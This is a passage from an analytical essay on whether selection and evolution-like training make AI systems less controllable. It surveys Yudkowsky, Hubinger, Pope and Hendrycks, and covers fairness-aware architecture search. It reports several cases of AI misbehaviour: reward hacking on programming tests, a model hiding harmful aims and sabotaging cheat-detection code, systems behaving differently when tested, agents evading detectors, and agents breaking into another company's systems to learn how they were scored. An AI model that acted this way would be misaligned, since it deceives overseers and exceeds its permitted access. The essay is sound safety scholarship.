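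Part of the disagreement comes from using "controllability" for two traits. It can mean that a system rarely tries to get around its limits, or that it would fail if it tried. Suppose one agent makes 10 attempts in 1,000 opportunities and succeeds in 1% of them, while a more capable agent makes 5 attempts and succeeds in half. The second agent is more controllable in the first sense because it tries half as often, but it gets past its limits 25 times as often. Boudry's argument is mostly about how often systems try, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's is largely about whether they succeed.

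### How to measure the correlation

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds in this debate. Breeders' methods suggest an experiment to measure the correlation between ability and controllability. Researchers could make several hundred variants of one agent and divide them into separate lines. In each generation, they would keep the most able fifth in some lines, keep the most controllable fifth in others, and choose parents at random in the rest.

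After ten generations, they would test every line for both traits, using tests that had played no part in the selection. If the lines selected for ability had become less controllable than the random ones, the correlation would be negative. Its size follows from the direct responses $R$ and the correlated responses $CR$:

$$r^2 = \frac{CR_Y}{R_Y} \times \frac{CR_X}{R_X}$$

In the cow example, each ratio is −0.21/0.69, which gives a correlation of −0.3. The experiment would need several lines of each kind, because any single line can drift by chance.

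The researchers would have to measure both kinds of controllability. For the first, they could count how often an agent stops when told to, uses only the files it is allowed to use, and leaves the test records alone. For the second, they could instruct it to break out of a sealed environment and count how often it succeeds.

Comparing commercial models would be easier but less informative. A company with more money and better researchers may produce models that are both more capable and better behaved, even if selecting for capability alone would make their behavior worse. Plant breeders face the same problem when good soil makes a plant both taller and healthier.

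An answer would also apply only to the kind of agent and the conditions tested. In single cages, Muir's commercial hens looked like the best of the three lines. An agent that is easy to control when it works alone for ten minutes may need a separate test for working with a hundred others for a week.

### Selecting on several traits

If the correlation is unfavourable, designers can select on controllability too. The simplest method is to rank candidates by a weighted sum, as a farmer might rank cows by milk yield plus 0.3 times docility. Designers can also set a minimum level of controllability and reject every candidate below it, however good its other results.

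Another method, multi-objective search, postpones the choice of weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search looks for the candidates that no other candidate dominates, which form the Pareto front. Suppose agent A scores 90 for ability and 60 for control, agent B scores 80 for both, and agent C scores 75 for ability and 70 for control. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so a person has to choose between them.

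Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, applied this to neural architecture search for face recognition. Developers usually pick the most accurate architecture first and then try to reduce its bias. The researchers suspected that the architecture was partly responsible for the bias.

Researchers trained 29 existing face-recognition architectures with various settings, 355 runs in all, on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. For each picture, they counted how many pictures of other people the network ranked as closer matches than a picture of the same person. The difference between the average counts for men and women was called the rank disparity. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between rank disparity and error rate was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. Selecting for accuracy alone would therefore have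 given designers little control over fairness.

The researchers then searched for low error and low disparity together. They started from an accurate design called DPN and allowed nine choices for each of three operations, which gives 729 architectures. The search could also vary the training settings. It used earlier results to predict which designs were worth trying, and was not an evolutionary method.

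| Trained on | Model | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Design from the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | Same design, with flipped labels | 4.95% | 0.18 |
| CelebA | ArcFace, an established method | 11.30% | 4.60 |
| CelebA | Best single design from the search | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| CelebA | Another design, with flipped labels | 5.20% | 0.03 |

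Flipping labels means deliberately mislabelling some training pictures of the group that the network recognises better. On CelebA, it almost eliminated the disparity for one design from the search but sharply raised error and disparity for the other two. Elsewhere, the paper gives a much lower error for ArcFace, 4.35%, so the improvement over ArcFace may be smaller than it appears in the table. On VGGFace2, the new design was slightly less accurate than DPN but somewhat fairer.

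Correlated responses can also help a designer. The search had measured fairness only by gender, but the new designs were also fairer than existing ones on a collection labelled by race and another labelled by age. This may be because they retained less information about group membership. A separate classifier correctly predicted a person's gender from the final layer of the VGGFace2 design 70% of the time, compared with 86 to 91% for three versions of DPN.

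But she can't count on that. Dooley and colleagues compared their VGGFace2 design with designs from two other search methods, one of them evolutionary. Theirs was the most accurate and the best on four measures of fairness. It was the worst of the three on a fifth measure, the error ratio, at 0.582 compared with 0.572 and 0.491. They also warn that a mathematical measure of fairness may not match what matters to the people affected.

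Holding a correlated trait constant slows progress on the main trait, so adding every conceivable measure to the search would not solve the problem. Holding one trait constant reduces progress by 9% if its correlation with the main trait is −0.3. Holding ten such traits constant would reduce it by 90% if they were uncorrelated with one another.

Testing for a trait may not protect it at all if the test is poor. Suppose true controllability has a correlation of −0.3 with ability, but scores on the controllability test have no correlation with ability, perhaps because the test contains only easy situations. The scores would stay the same across generations, so the designer would see no reason to select on them more strongly. Meanwhile, true controllability would fall by 0.21 standard deviations a generation, just as it would without the test.

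Muir reduced pecking without measuring it, because pecking caused deaths and lost eggs, which lowered the results of the whole cage. A designer can also protect a trait she has never thought of, if it affects something she scores. But if a program causes harm only after release, to people who had no part in the test, that harm can't affect which programs the search keeps.

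## Whether selected behaviour brings the intended values

Designers who select AI systems by their test results are choosing among behaviours. They hope a system that behaves well in tests also has values that will make it behave well elsewhere. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people today try to have as many children as they can.

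### The argument from human evolution

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants.
2. For the most part, humans do not value leaving as many descendants as possible.
3. So a system can do well by the criterion that selected it without making that criterion its own goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He regards humans as the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence, and he expects AI training to turn out similarly.

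Yudkowsky explains this by distinguishing beliefs from goals. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which lower its score, so training tends to correct the belief. A wrong goal that agrees with the score in every situation tested never lowers it, so training has nothing to correct. Such a system can become very capable while its goal stays wrong, and the difference shows only when new options appear. For humans, contraception was one of those options. Yudkowsky adds that the break came late, well after the introduction of farming, when technology was changing much faster than natural selection could respond.

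Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the criterion used in training the base objective. Training sometimes produces a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well by some internal criterion, which they call the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the designers want, which corresponds to the gap between intention and fitness function described in the first section. Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, which corresponds to the gap between fitness function and value.

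One example is an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It gets the same reward whether it has learned to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red object, it might go skilfully to the red object instead of the door.

Hubinger and colleagues also use the comparison with evolution, but in a footnote they call it an "evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. They treat it as, at most, an existence proof. An existence proof is enough to show that an outer criterion need not become an inner goal, but not enough to support Yudkowsky's expectation that it won't.

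### When selection produces a system that searches

Most organisms have no mesa-objective. Plants, for instance, follow fixed responses that evolution has tuned. Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to suggest when training will produce a system that searches for itself instead. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, and the system will face $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different response. Training can spend its bits on tuning those responses, or it can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a system that supplies $x$ bits of its own whenever it meets a situation. The best choice is

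$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Tuning must be divided among all $N$ kinds of situation, while the system can apply its own search to whichever one it is in. If $P = 100$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, then with two kinds of situation the best $x$ is 1, and nearly all the budget goes into tuning. With 20 kinds, the best $x$ is 10. The whole budget then goes into the ability to search, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of the 5 that tuning alone would give.

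A wrong goal can go unnoticed in narrow tests, as it did among the red doors. Varied tests reveal more wrong goals, but in this model they also favour systems that choose their actions by an internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting each system to a narrow task. They also guess that penalising long computation would discourage internal search, while penalising long programs would encourage it. They present these ideas as hypotheses and describe the whole model as a toy.

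A system can have the wrong values without doing any internal search. The shield-collecting agent from the first section had a lasting disposition that its designers didn't want, and observers could see that without finding a planner inside it.

### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether and responds to each step of the argument.

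He disputes the first premise, arguing that evolution directly selected genomes rather than values. Genomes set up a brain, the way it learns and the experiences it finds rewarding, and people then acquire their values from experience. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. When a person dies, everything they learned is lost except what culture passes on. Gradient training, by contrast, adjusts the same weights that produce the system's behaviour.

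Pope accepts the second premise, that evolution did not make humans value genetic fitness, but thinks this was predictable. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured a brain that learned to value it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about human values. Pope also denies that modern people resemble a trained system released into a new environment. Each person learns afresh, so a Stone Age hunter and a modern office worker are two separate training runs on different data. The office worker likes ice cream because eating it was rewarding when she was growing up.

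He therefore thinks the conclusion doesn't carry over to AI unless developers copy what was peculiar about evolution. They would have to build an inner learner whose reward didn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never intervene while it learned.

Readers had already raised a difficulty with this reasoning in the comments on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, an earlier essay by Pope. One points out that training examples can't distinguish two goals that differ only in situations the examples leave out. Another makes the same point about Pope's advice not to reward AI systems for bad actions, because developers can't withhold rewards for an action that becomes possible only after training.

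The shield collector is evidence for these readers' view. Training acted directly on the agent's weights and the reward was correct, but the agent still acquired an unwanted disposition. Shah and colleagues largely prevented this by lengthening the training episodes, a remedy that natural selection could not have planned. Pope is therefore right that developers have means of correction that evolution lacked, but his distinction between genomes and weights doesn't solve the problem that different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.

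Quintin Pope holds that once we understand why something happened in evolution, and see that the cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard of proof would also rule out most other arguments from comparable cases. That is fair, but an analogy is much weaker when the suspected cause is missing.

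*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the premises in another way, arguing that human intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's measure, and that if intelligent species often turned against reproduction, we should expect to find traces of extinct ones. There are more than eight billion people, but that number mostly reflects how people behaved before they had much choice about having children. In more than half of all countries, women now have too few children to replace the population.

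*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection acts. On that view, selection favoured particular traits, and AI systems should likewise tend to do what developers selected them to do. In terms of Sober's sieve, evolution selected for traits such as sexual desire and attachment to children because they caused people to leave descendants, and people do still value sex and their children. This makes the human case less alarming, but it also means designers should expect whatever dispositions caused good scores, which may not include a wish to score well.

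Like Yudkowsky, Pope doesn't expect trained systems to value their own training score. He notes that people's brains constantly learn to predict what they will see, yet nobody longs to sit in a dark room where prediction is easy. The two disagree about whether designers can foresee and steer the values that do form.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the analogy with natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding. If so, the tame foxes are better evidence than human birth rates, and they suggest that people can select for a disposition they measure. Breeding has limits too. Boudry and Friederich observe that dogs still bite and that cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. But those instincts came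 from wild ancestors, which AI systems don't have.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in this, because they were replying to critics of their own AI work, but experiments on AI systems are better evidence than either analogy.

### Which software methods resemble evolution

Pope's distinction between selecting a learner and adjusting what it has learned divides the methods described earlier.

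| Method | What selection or training changes | Main source of the system's dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing evolution | Architecture | The data and score in the inner loop |
| Search for learning rules or internal rewards | How the system learns, or what it finds rewarding | The rule and the system's own experience |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around a fixed language model | The model's earlier training, and the code |
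| Population-based training | Weights and training settings | Inherited weights and further training |
| Evolution strategies applied to weights | Weights | The starting model and the score |
| Gradient training | Weights | The starting model, the data and the score |

Architecture searches have the same two-level structure as evolution, and Pope names them as an example. But he thinks the choice of architecture has almost no effect on values compared with the choice of training data. A designer who runs ageing evolution still writes the inner loop's objective herself, so she hasn't left the system's values to the search.

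Searching for internal rewards is much closer to biology. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto put simulated agents in a small world with two boxes and measured fitness only by how often an agent ate. The agents learned from an internal reward instead, and the researchers searched for the reward that led to the most eating over a lifetime. In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of an agent's life. The best internal reward made agents value opening boxes for its own sake, because agents that had practised were ready when the food arrived. The fitness function was correct and the search succeeded, but the selected agents had a goal that the fitness function did not contain.

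Evolution shapes the brain only indirectly, through DNA, which is far too short to specify every connection. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such an "information funnel" favours compact general methods, including internal search, over long lists of fixed responses. Gradient training has no such funnel because it sets the weights directly. A search for architectures might have one, since a single design has to suit many problems.

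### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies can also adjust the weights of a finished language model. The computer makes slightly altered copies, scores them and moves the weights towards those of the better ones. In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that this worked on models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per generation. Most researchers had assumed it could not work for models with billions of weights. On an arithmetic puzzle, the method did better than standard reinforcement learning methods.

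The researchers also claimed that evolution strategies were less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. They trained a model to give short answers and scored it only on length. Under reinforcement learning, the model could start giving short, nonsensical answers unless they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They didn't see this with evolution strategies, even without the penalty.

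A possible reason is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of weights instead of a single point. They try to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

which is the average reward $R$ of copies made by adding random changes $\varepsilon$ of size $\sigma$ to the weights $\theta$. Suppose a trick earns 1 point when it works and nothing when it fails, while honest work earns 0.6. If the trick works in only 40% of the altered copies, it averages 0.4 and loses to honest work. If it works in 90% of them, it wins easily.

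The method may discourage tricks that break easily, but it doesn't protect against ones that work reliably. One GenProg program deleted the file of correct answers, a trick that would work for almost any copy that tried it. The experiment on short answers was also small and used a very simple score, length, so it can't show how the method behaves when a model can edit its own tests.

Later work by Abdi and colleagues, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), was less favourable on other points. Evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning but didn't match it, and the models lost more of their earlier abilities. The method also changed far more of the weights than reinforcement learning did, and by much larger amounts. If a model's good behaviour comes from earlier training and the new score doesn't measure it, a method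 that disturbs many weights could damage that behaviour too.

### How cheating spread to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on how a flawed reward affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They taught a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, in one version by training it on documents that described them. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, chosen because cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

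As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to behave badly in ways that had not been rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help with code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Pope expects that training a model to do something in one situation will make it do similar things in similar situations. This experiment fits that rule only if "similar" is defined broadly, since sabotaging a colleague's research and ending a program early have little in common except dishonesty. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had found the same kind of spread without using any reward. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, it gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated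 questions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Ordinary safety training, using prompts like those in a chat, made the model behave well in conversation. It still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.
- Safety training on a wider variety of tasks was more effective.
- Preventing the model from cheating in the first place prevented the wider misbehaviour as well.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

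The last remedy, inoculation prompting, is the most revealing. The reward favoured the same tricks on the same tasks with and without the added instruction, and the model learned them in both cases, but the instruction changed what the tricks meant. The researchers think the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes together with other kinds of wrongdoing, so cheating against its instructions makes it more like a wrongdoer in general, while cheating with permission is only following instructions. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour did not appear when the request said the insecure code was for a computer security class.

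The experiment is direct evidence that selecting a behaviour doesn't determine which values come with it. It is also evidence that designers can have some control over those values, because they changed them by adding a few words. The experiment can't show how often selection brings unintended values in ordinary training, since the researchers taught the model about the tricks and picked tasks where they would work.

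### Whether AI systems have goals

Boudry would object to much of this vocabulary because he thinks the word "goal" covers two different things. An evolved creature has drives that stay with it in every situation, belong to a coherent self and include a deep urge to survive, whereas a digital system has narrow targets that depend on the context and no self to preserve. A language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. Many products are also loose collections of models that start up for one job and then stop, with no lasting entity that could want anything.

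Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. In biology, a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth with misleading wing patterns does not know it is deceiving, but its genes spread if the trick works. Whether a released language model fools anybody has no effect on its future copies, so he thinks it only appears to deceive.

This is true of a model only after selection has ended. During an evolutionary search, a candidate that misleads the test leaves more copies than one that doesn't, which is the feedback loop Boudry asks for. Agent 114, for example, could have misled its test by deleting the markers that recorded its tool use. Even without this feedback loop, a system that reliably conceals what it has done causes the same trouble for the people relying on its reports.

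A reader of his essay replies that agents already pursue goals, though over short periods such as an hour, and that the length of task they can manage is doubling about every seven months. Those figures are now out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its estimate rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

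Longer tasks only partly weaken Boudry's objection. An agent that works for 12 hours has to keep pursuing an aim despite many obstacles, and it fails if someone stops it, so it may have a reason to avoid being stopped. But the aim can still end with the task. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation was scored. That aim was as narrow as Boudry's objection requires, but the agents still broke into another company's systems.

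The Anthropic experiment partly supports each side. The misbehaviour extended beyond the programming tasks that produced it, appearing in conversations, research work and questions about goals. After ordinary safety training, though, it depended on the context, as Boudry would predict. Designers need to know how general a bad disposition is, and they can investigate that without deciding whether the system has a self.

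### Testing for values by behaviour alone

AI developers, like dog breeders, mostly have to judge by behaviour, as Boudry concedes. But breeders kept their animals in roughly the conditions they were breeding them for, while an AI developer may want a system for situations where she can't test it.

A designer can choose tests in which different values lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent seeks either doors or red things, and she thinks the two goals are equally likely. After 1,000 mazes with red doors, the odds are still even, because both kinds of agent would have behaved identically every time. She then puts a blue door and a red ball in one maze. If each kind of agent follows its goal 95% of the time, one trip to the door makes the odds 19 to 1 that the agent seeks doors, and a second trip makes them 361 to 1.

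She may not know that colour is the feature to worry about. Suppose the doors in training always shared ten features, such as being red, tall and on the left. If she decides at random in each maze whether each feature goes with the door, any one feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of accompanying the door in all ten mazes. Ten mazes would then separate the door from each of the ten features at least once about 99% of the time. But randomising helps only with features that she varies, and the designers of a chat-based safety test may never have thought of the difference between chatting and working as an agent.

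Repeating a test is less useful if the system can recognise it. MIRI's essay argues that an AI system which understands its situation could choose its behaviour to deceive its evaluators, so that no amount of observation would reveal its aims. Ofria's programs produced a similar result without any understanding, by replicating slowly only in the test environment. Yudkowsky's argument would apply fully only to a system that can reliably tell when people are testing it. Making tests hard to distinguish from real work reduces the risk, but designers can't easily check whether they have succeeded.

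Reading the system's reasoning can help, as it did when MacDiarmid and colleagues found the model planning to hide its aims. Yudkowsky warns against using such readings in training. If designers reward a model whenever a detector finds no bad thoughts, they favour both models with better thoughts and models whose bad thoughts the detector misses. Suppose that 10% of candidates have a harmful aim, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects none of the others. One round of rejection cuts the harmful share to about 1.1%. If the misses are random, a second round cuts it to about 0.11%. But if the survivors passed because the detector can't read their kind of reasoning, and their copies reason the same way, the second round removes none of them.

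## Whether competition takes the choice away from designers

Even a designer who could test a system's values perfectly might release a system whose values she dislikes, because otherwise a rival would take her customers. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that such competition will eventually determine what AI systems are like, regardless of what their designers want.

### Hendrycks's argument

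His 2023 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Systems differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and people copy some more than others.
2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes selection strong and weakens the safety measures that would oppose it.
3. Selection of this kind favours selfish traits.
4. So the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

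Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Hendrycks's examples include an AI that leaves workers jobless, one that pleads "please don't turn me off", and one that helps people build systems that perform better but happen to be harder to understand.

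By this definition, a mechanical loom that put weavers out of work would also count as selfish, so the conclusion is easier to establish and less alarming than it sounds. Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition, under which a system is selfish to the extent that its unconditional goals include its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, regardless of what its designers want. Competition could fill the economy with AI systems that are selfish in Hendrycks's sense without producing any that are selfish in Boudry and Friederich's.

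Hendrycks illustrates the process with a story in which companies give their AI agents goals and limits, such as "don't break the law". Some companies weaken this limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents behave like the others most of the time, but do better whenever a profitable crime would go unnoticed. These companies gain an advantage, and others copy them. Companies also stop checking agents that have gone months without needing correction. They replace the agents that are easy to switch off and keep the ones their daily work depends on.

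Fines alone would not remove the less scrupulous agent's advantage. Suppose a crime earns $1 million if it goes unnoticed and costs $9 million if it is caught. The crime pays on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. An agent that estimates this chance well will break the law only when the crime pays, so it will still earn more on average than an agent that always obeys the law. To remove this advantage, buyers or regulators would have to reject the agent for its willingness to break the law, which they would need to discover before it acts.

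### From dog breeding to blind selection

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks compares it to the history of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft then built its new browser, Edge, on Chrome's underlying technology, so Chrome's design spread even through a competitor. AI models can inherit traits in a similarly loose way. A model trained from scratch still resembles earlier ones if its developers reuse their architecture, data and training environments.

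In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith, in which a trait must help cause the differences in how much systems get copied. Under this version, selection will favour selfishness only if being selfish gets a system copied more.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks hasn't shown that competition takes the choice away from designers. They object that his conditions also cover dog breeding, which has produced many meek breeds, while his predictions fit only blind selection.

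Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them. One could still call the spaniel selfish, since its genes use floppy ears to "manipulate" people into breeding more spaniels, but Boudry and Friederich consider this description harmless and useless. Describing genes as selfish helps mainly when no one is choosing the traits.

They also discuss a more serious objection, that an AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They answer that a system must already be somewhat selfish to want to hide it, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They are right that deception can't explain the origin of selfishness, but an unwanted disposition can also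 come from training, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with flawed rewards, and selection will then preserve it as long as tests don't detect it.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe. Their argument implies that the outcome depends on what the selectors want, so it is reassuring only if the selectors want good things and can choose them despite competition.

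### Two companies in one market

A single designer loses control of a system when it turns out to value something she didn't intend, like the agent that kept collecting shields. Better tests would help with that problem. They wouldn't help when every designer gets exactly the system she asked for but competition keeps her from asking for the one she would prefer, because she already knows what she is getting.

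Suppose two companies are building AI agents for a market worth 10. Each can be careful and spend an extra year making its agent obey the law, or be hasty and skip that work. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is hasty, it reaches the market first and takes 9, leaving 1 for its rival. The companies' owners also dislike lawless agents, so each lawless agent lowers both owners' payoffs by 2, whichever company built it.

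| | Company B is careful | Company B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| Company A is hasty | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by being hasty, and the same is true of B. Both are therefore hasty and end up with 1, although each would have had 5 if both had been careful.

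If the owners had stronger principles and counted each hasty agent as a loss of 5 instead of 2, both companies would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. But a careful company facing a hasty rival without such principles would still have only a tenth of the market. If sales pay for the next generation of systems, most of that generation will come from the rival. Competition can therefore change the industry's products without changing anyone's mind, by changing which companies remain to make the choice.

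Either the law or customers can reverse the result. With the original numbers, a fine of more than 2 for each hasty release makes care the better choice for both companies. If customers avoid lawless agents, so that a careful company takes 9 from a hasty rival, care is the better choice even without a fine. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, though he doesn't expect such coordination by default.

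### What buyers reward

Hendrycks compares two chess programs to show that competition erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned by playing against itself and was soon far stronger, but people can't inspect its reasons in the same way. He thinks developers across the field have similarly given up transparency at each step to gain performance. This is good evidence that buyers and researchers have not insisted on transparency, but weaker evidence about safety as a whole, because a chess program poses little danger even when it is opaque.

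Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that became safer while companies competed. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident because passengers care about safety. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the discovery of serious security failures led to expensive settlements that helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Some analysts now consider the safety rules excessive.

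Both industries had strict regulation, so they show that competition can coexist with safety, not that competition alone produces it. Passengers also have an obvious reason to avoid an airline whose planes crash, while the buyer of an AI agent has less reason to object if it deceives other people on the buyer's behalf.

Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that a general-purpose AI system could do harm in far more ways than a reactor, including some nobody has thought of. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, and regulators can write rules for each. Boudry and Friederich still see no reason why the wider range of possible harms should favour selfishness, since a system with many uses will also face many kinds of test.

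Evidence from the AI market is mixed. In March 2023, Hendrycks warned that rewarding systems for answers people approve of could produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users' ratings had encouraged the flattery, but OpenAI removed the worst of it after users complained.

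Hendrycks also predicted that people would protest losing AI systems they had grown attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. Users' attachment can therefore keep a model in use after its developer has decided to replace it, even if the model has no desire to survive.

On the other side, Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Scores on alignment tests have risen, as noted earlier, but Boudry also describes today's systems as sycophantic and annoyingly averse to risk. Users like systems that follow their instructions and systems that flatter them, so a market can select for both obedience and flattery. Neither trait resembles the ruthlessness in Hendrycks's story, though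 flattery fits his broader definition of selfishness.

### Selection after release

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that a developer's choices are only the first stage of selection. In passages that Boudry quotes, they point out that platforms may favour systems that hold people's attention or evade filters, while adversaries favour systems that are good at attacking. Even if a company selects for docility before release, others may select for different traits afterwards.

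When selection acts in stages, the advantages multiply:

$$w = w_{\text{developer}} \times w_{\text{platform}}$$

Suppose a developer is half as likely to keep a variant if it has an addictive style, but platforms make three times as many copies of each variant that has it. The overall advantage is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, the same as for the brown beetles, so the addictive style would spread from half the population to 98% in ten generations. To stop it spreading, the developer would have to reject at least two-thirds of the addictive variants she would otherwise have kept.

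This calculation assumes that the next generation descends from the copies in use. If a company builds each new model from its own stored version, platforms can change which models people encounter without changing what the next model inherits. In practice, it is hard to keep use from affecting inheritance. A company may train its next model on users' conversations and ratings, or put more money into whichever product sells best. With open-weight models, new models can be built directly from a user's altered copy.

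Boudry replies that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. Medieval crops and dog breeds also came from the separate, often unconscious choices of thousands of people. He argues that because those people wanted different things, they were less likely to produce a single dangerous type. If bad actors breed AI systems for addictiveness, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

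Having many different selectors keeps a trait from becoming universal only if they disagree about that trait. If ten groups of users each adapt an open-weight model to a different profession, but all dislike refusals, the ten versions will develop different skills and all refuse less often. Similarly, dog breeders produced animals as different as greyhounds and pugs, but hardly any of them wanted a dog that attacked its owner.

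For the original developer, it also makes little practical difference whether she lost the choice to blind selection or to a platform's marketing department. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry finds the question misleading, because growers and buyers wanted the drug. But even if he is right, designers could still easily lose the choice to other people.

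Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments can follow this principle more easily than competing companies can, because a company that takes precautions alone may lose its customers.

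### Cowen's demand for a model

Soon after Hendrycks published his paper, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that the paper consisted of verbal arguments, and he asked for a formal model. He also noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

The first was that people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doubted that many people want ruthless assistants. The second was the principal-agent contract, in which one party pays another according to results. In economic theory, such a contract can work perfectly if the agent doesn't mind risk, because the agent can then bear all the gains and losses of its work. Agents that dislike risk do less than they should. People might stop investing in an AI that did no work at all, which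 would give them some influence over which systems spread, although a contract can only motivate a system that wants the payment.

Hendrycks considered some reasons why AI systems might evolve to help people. One was reciprocity, or helping those who help you, but he expected it to last only as long as humans had something to offer. Another was kin selection, in which organisms help relatives that share their genes. An AI's closest relatives would be other AIs, so he thought kin selection, if it had any effect, would turn AI systems against humans.

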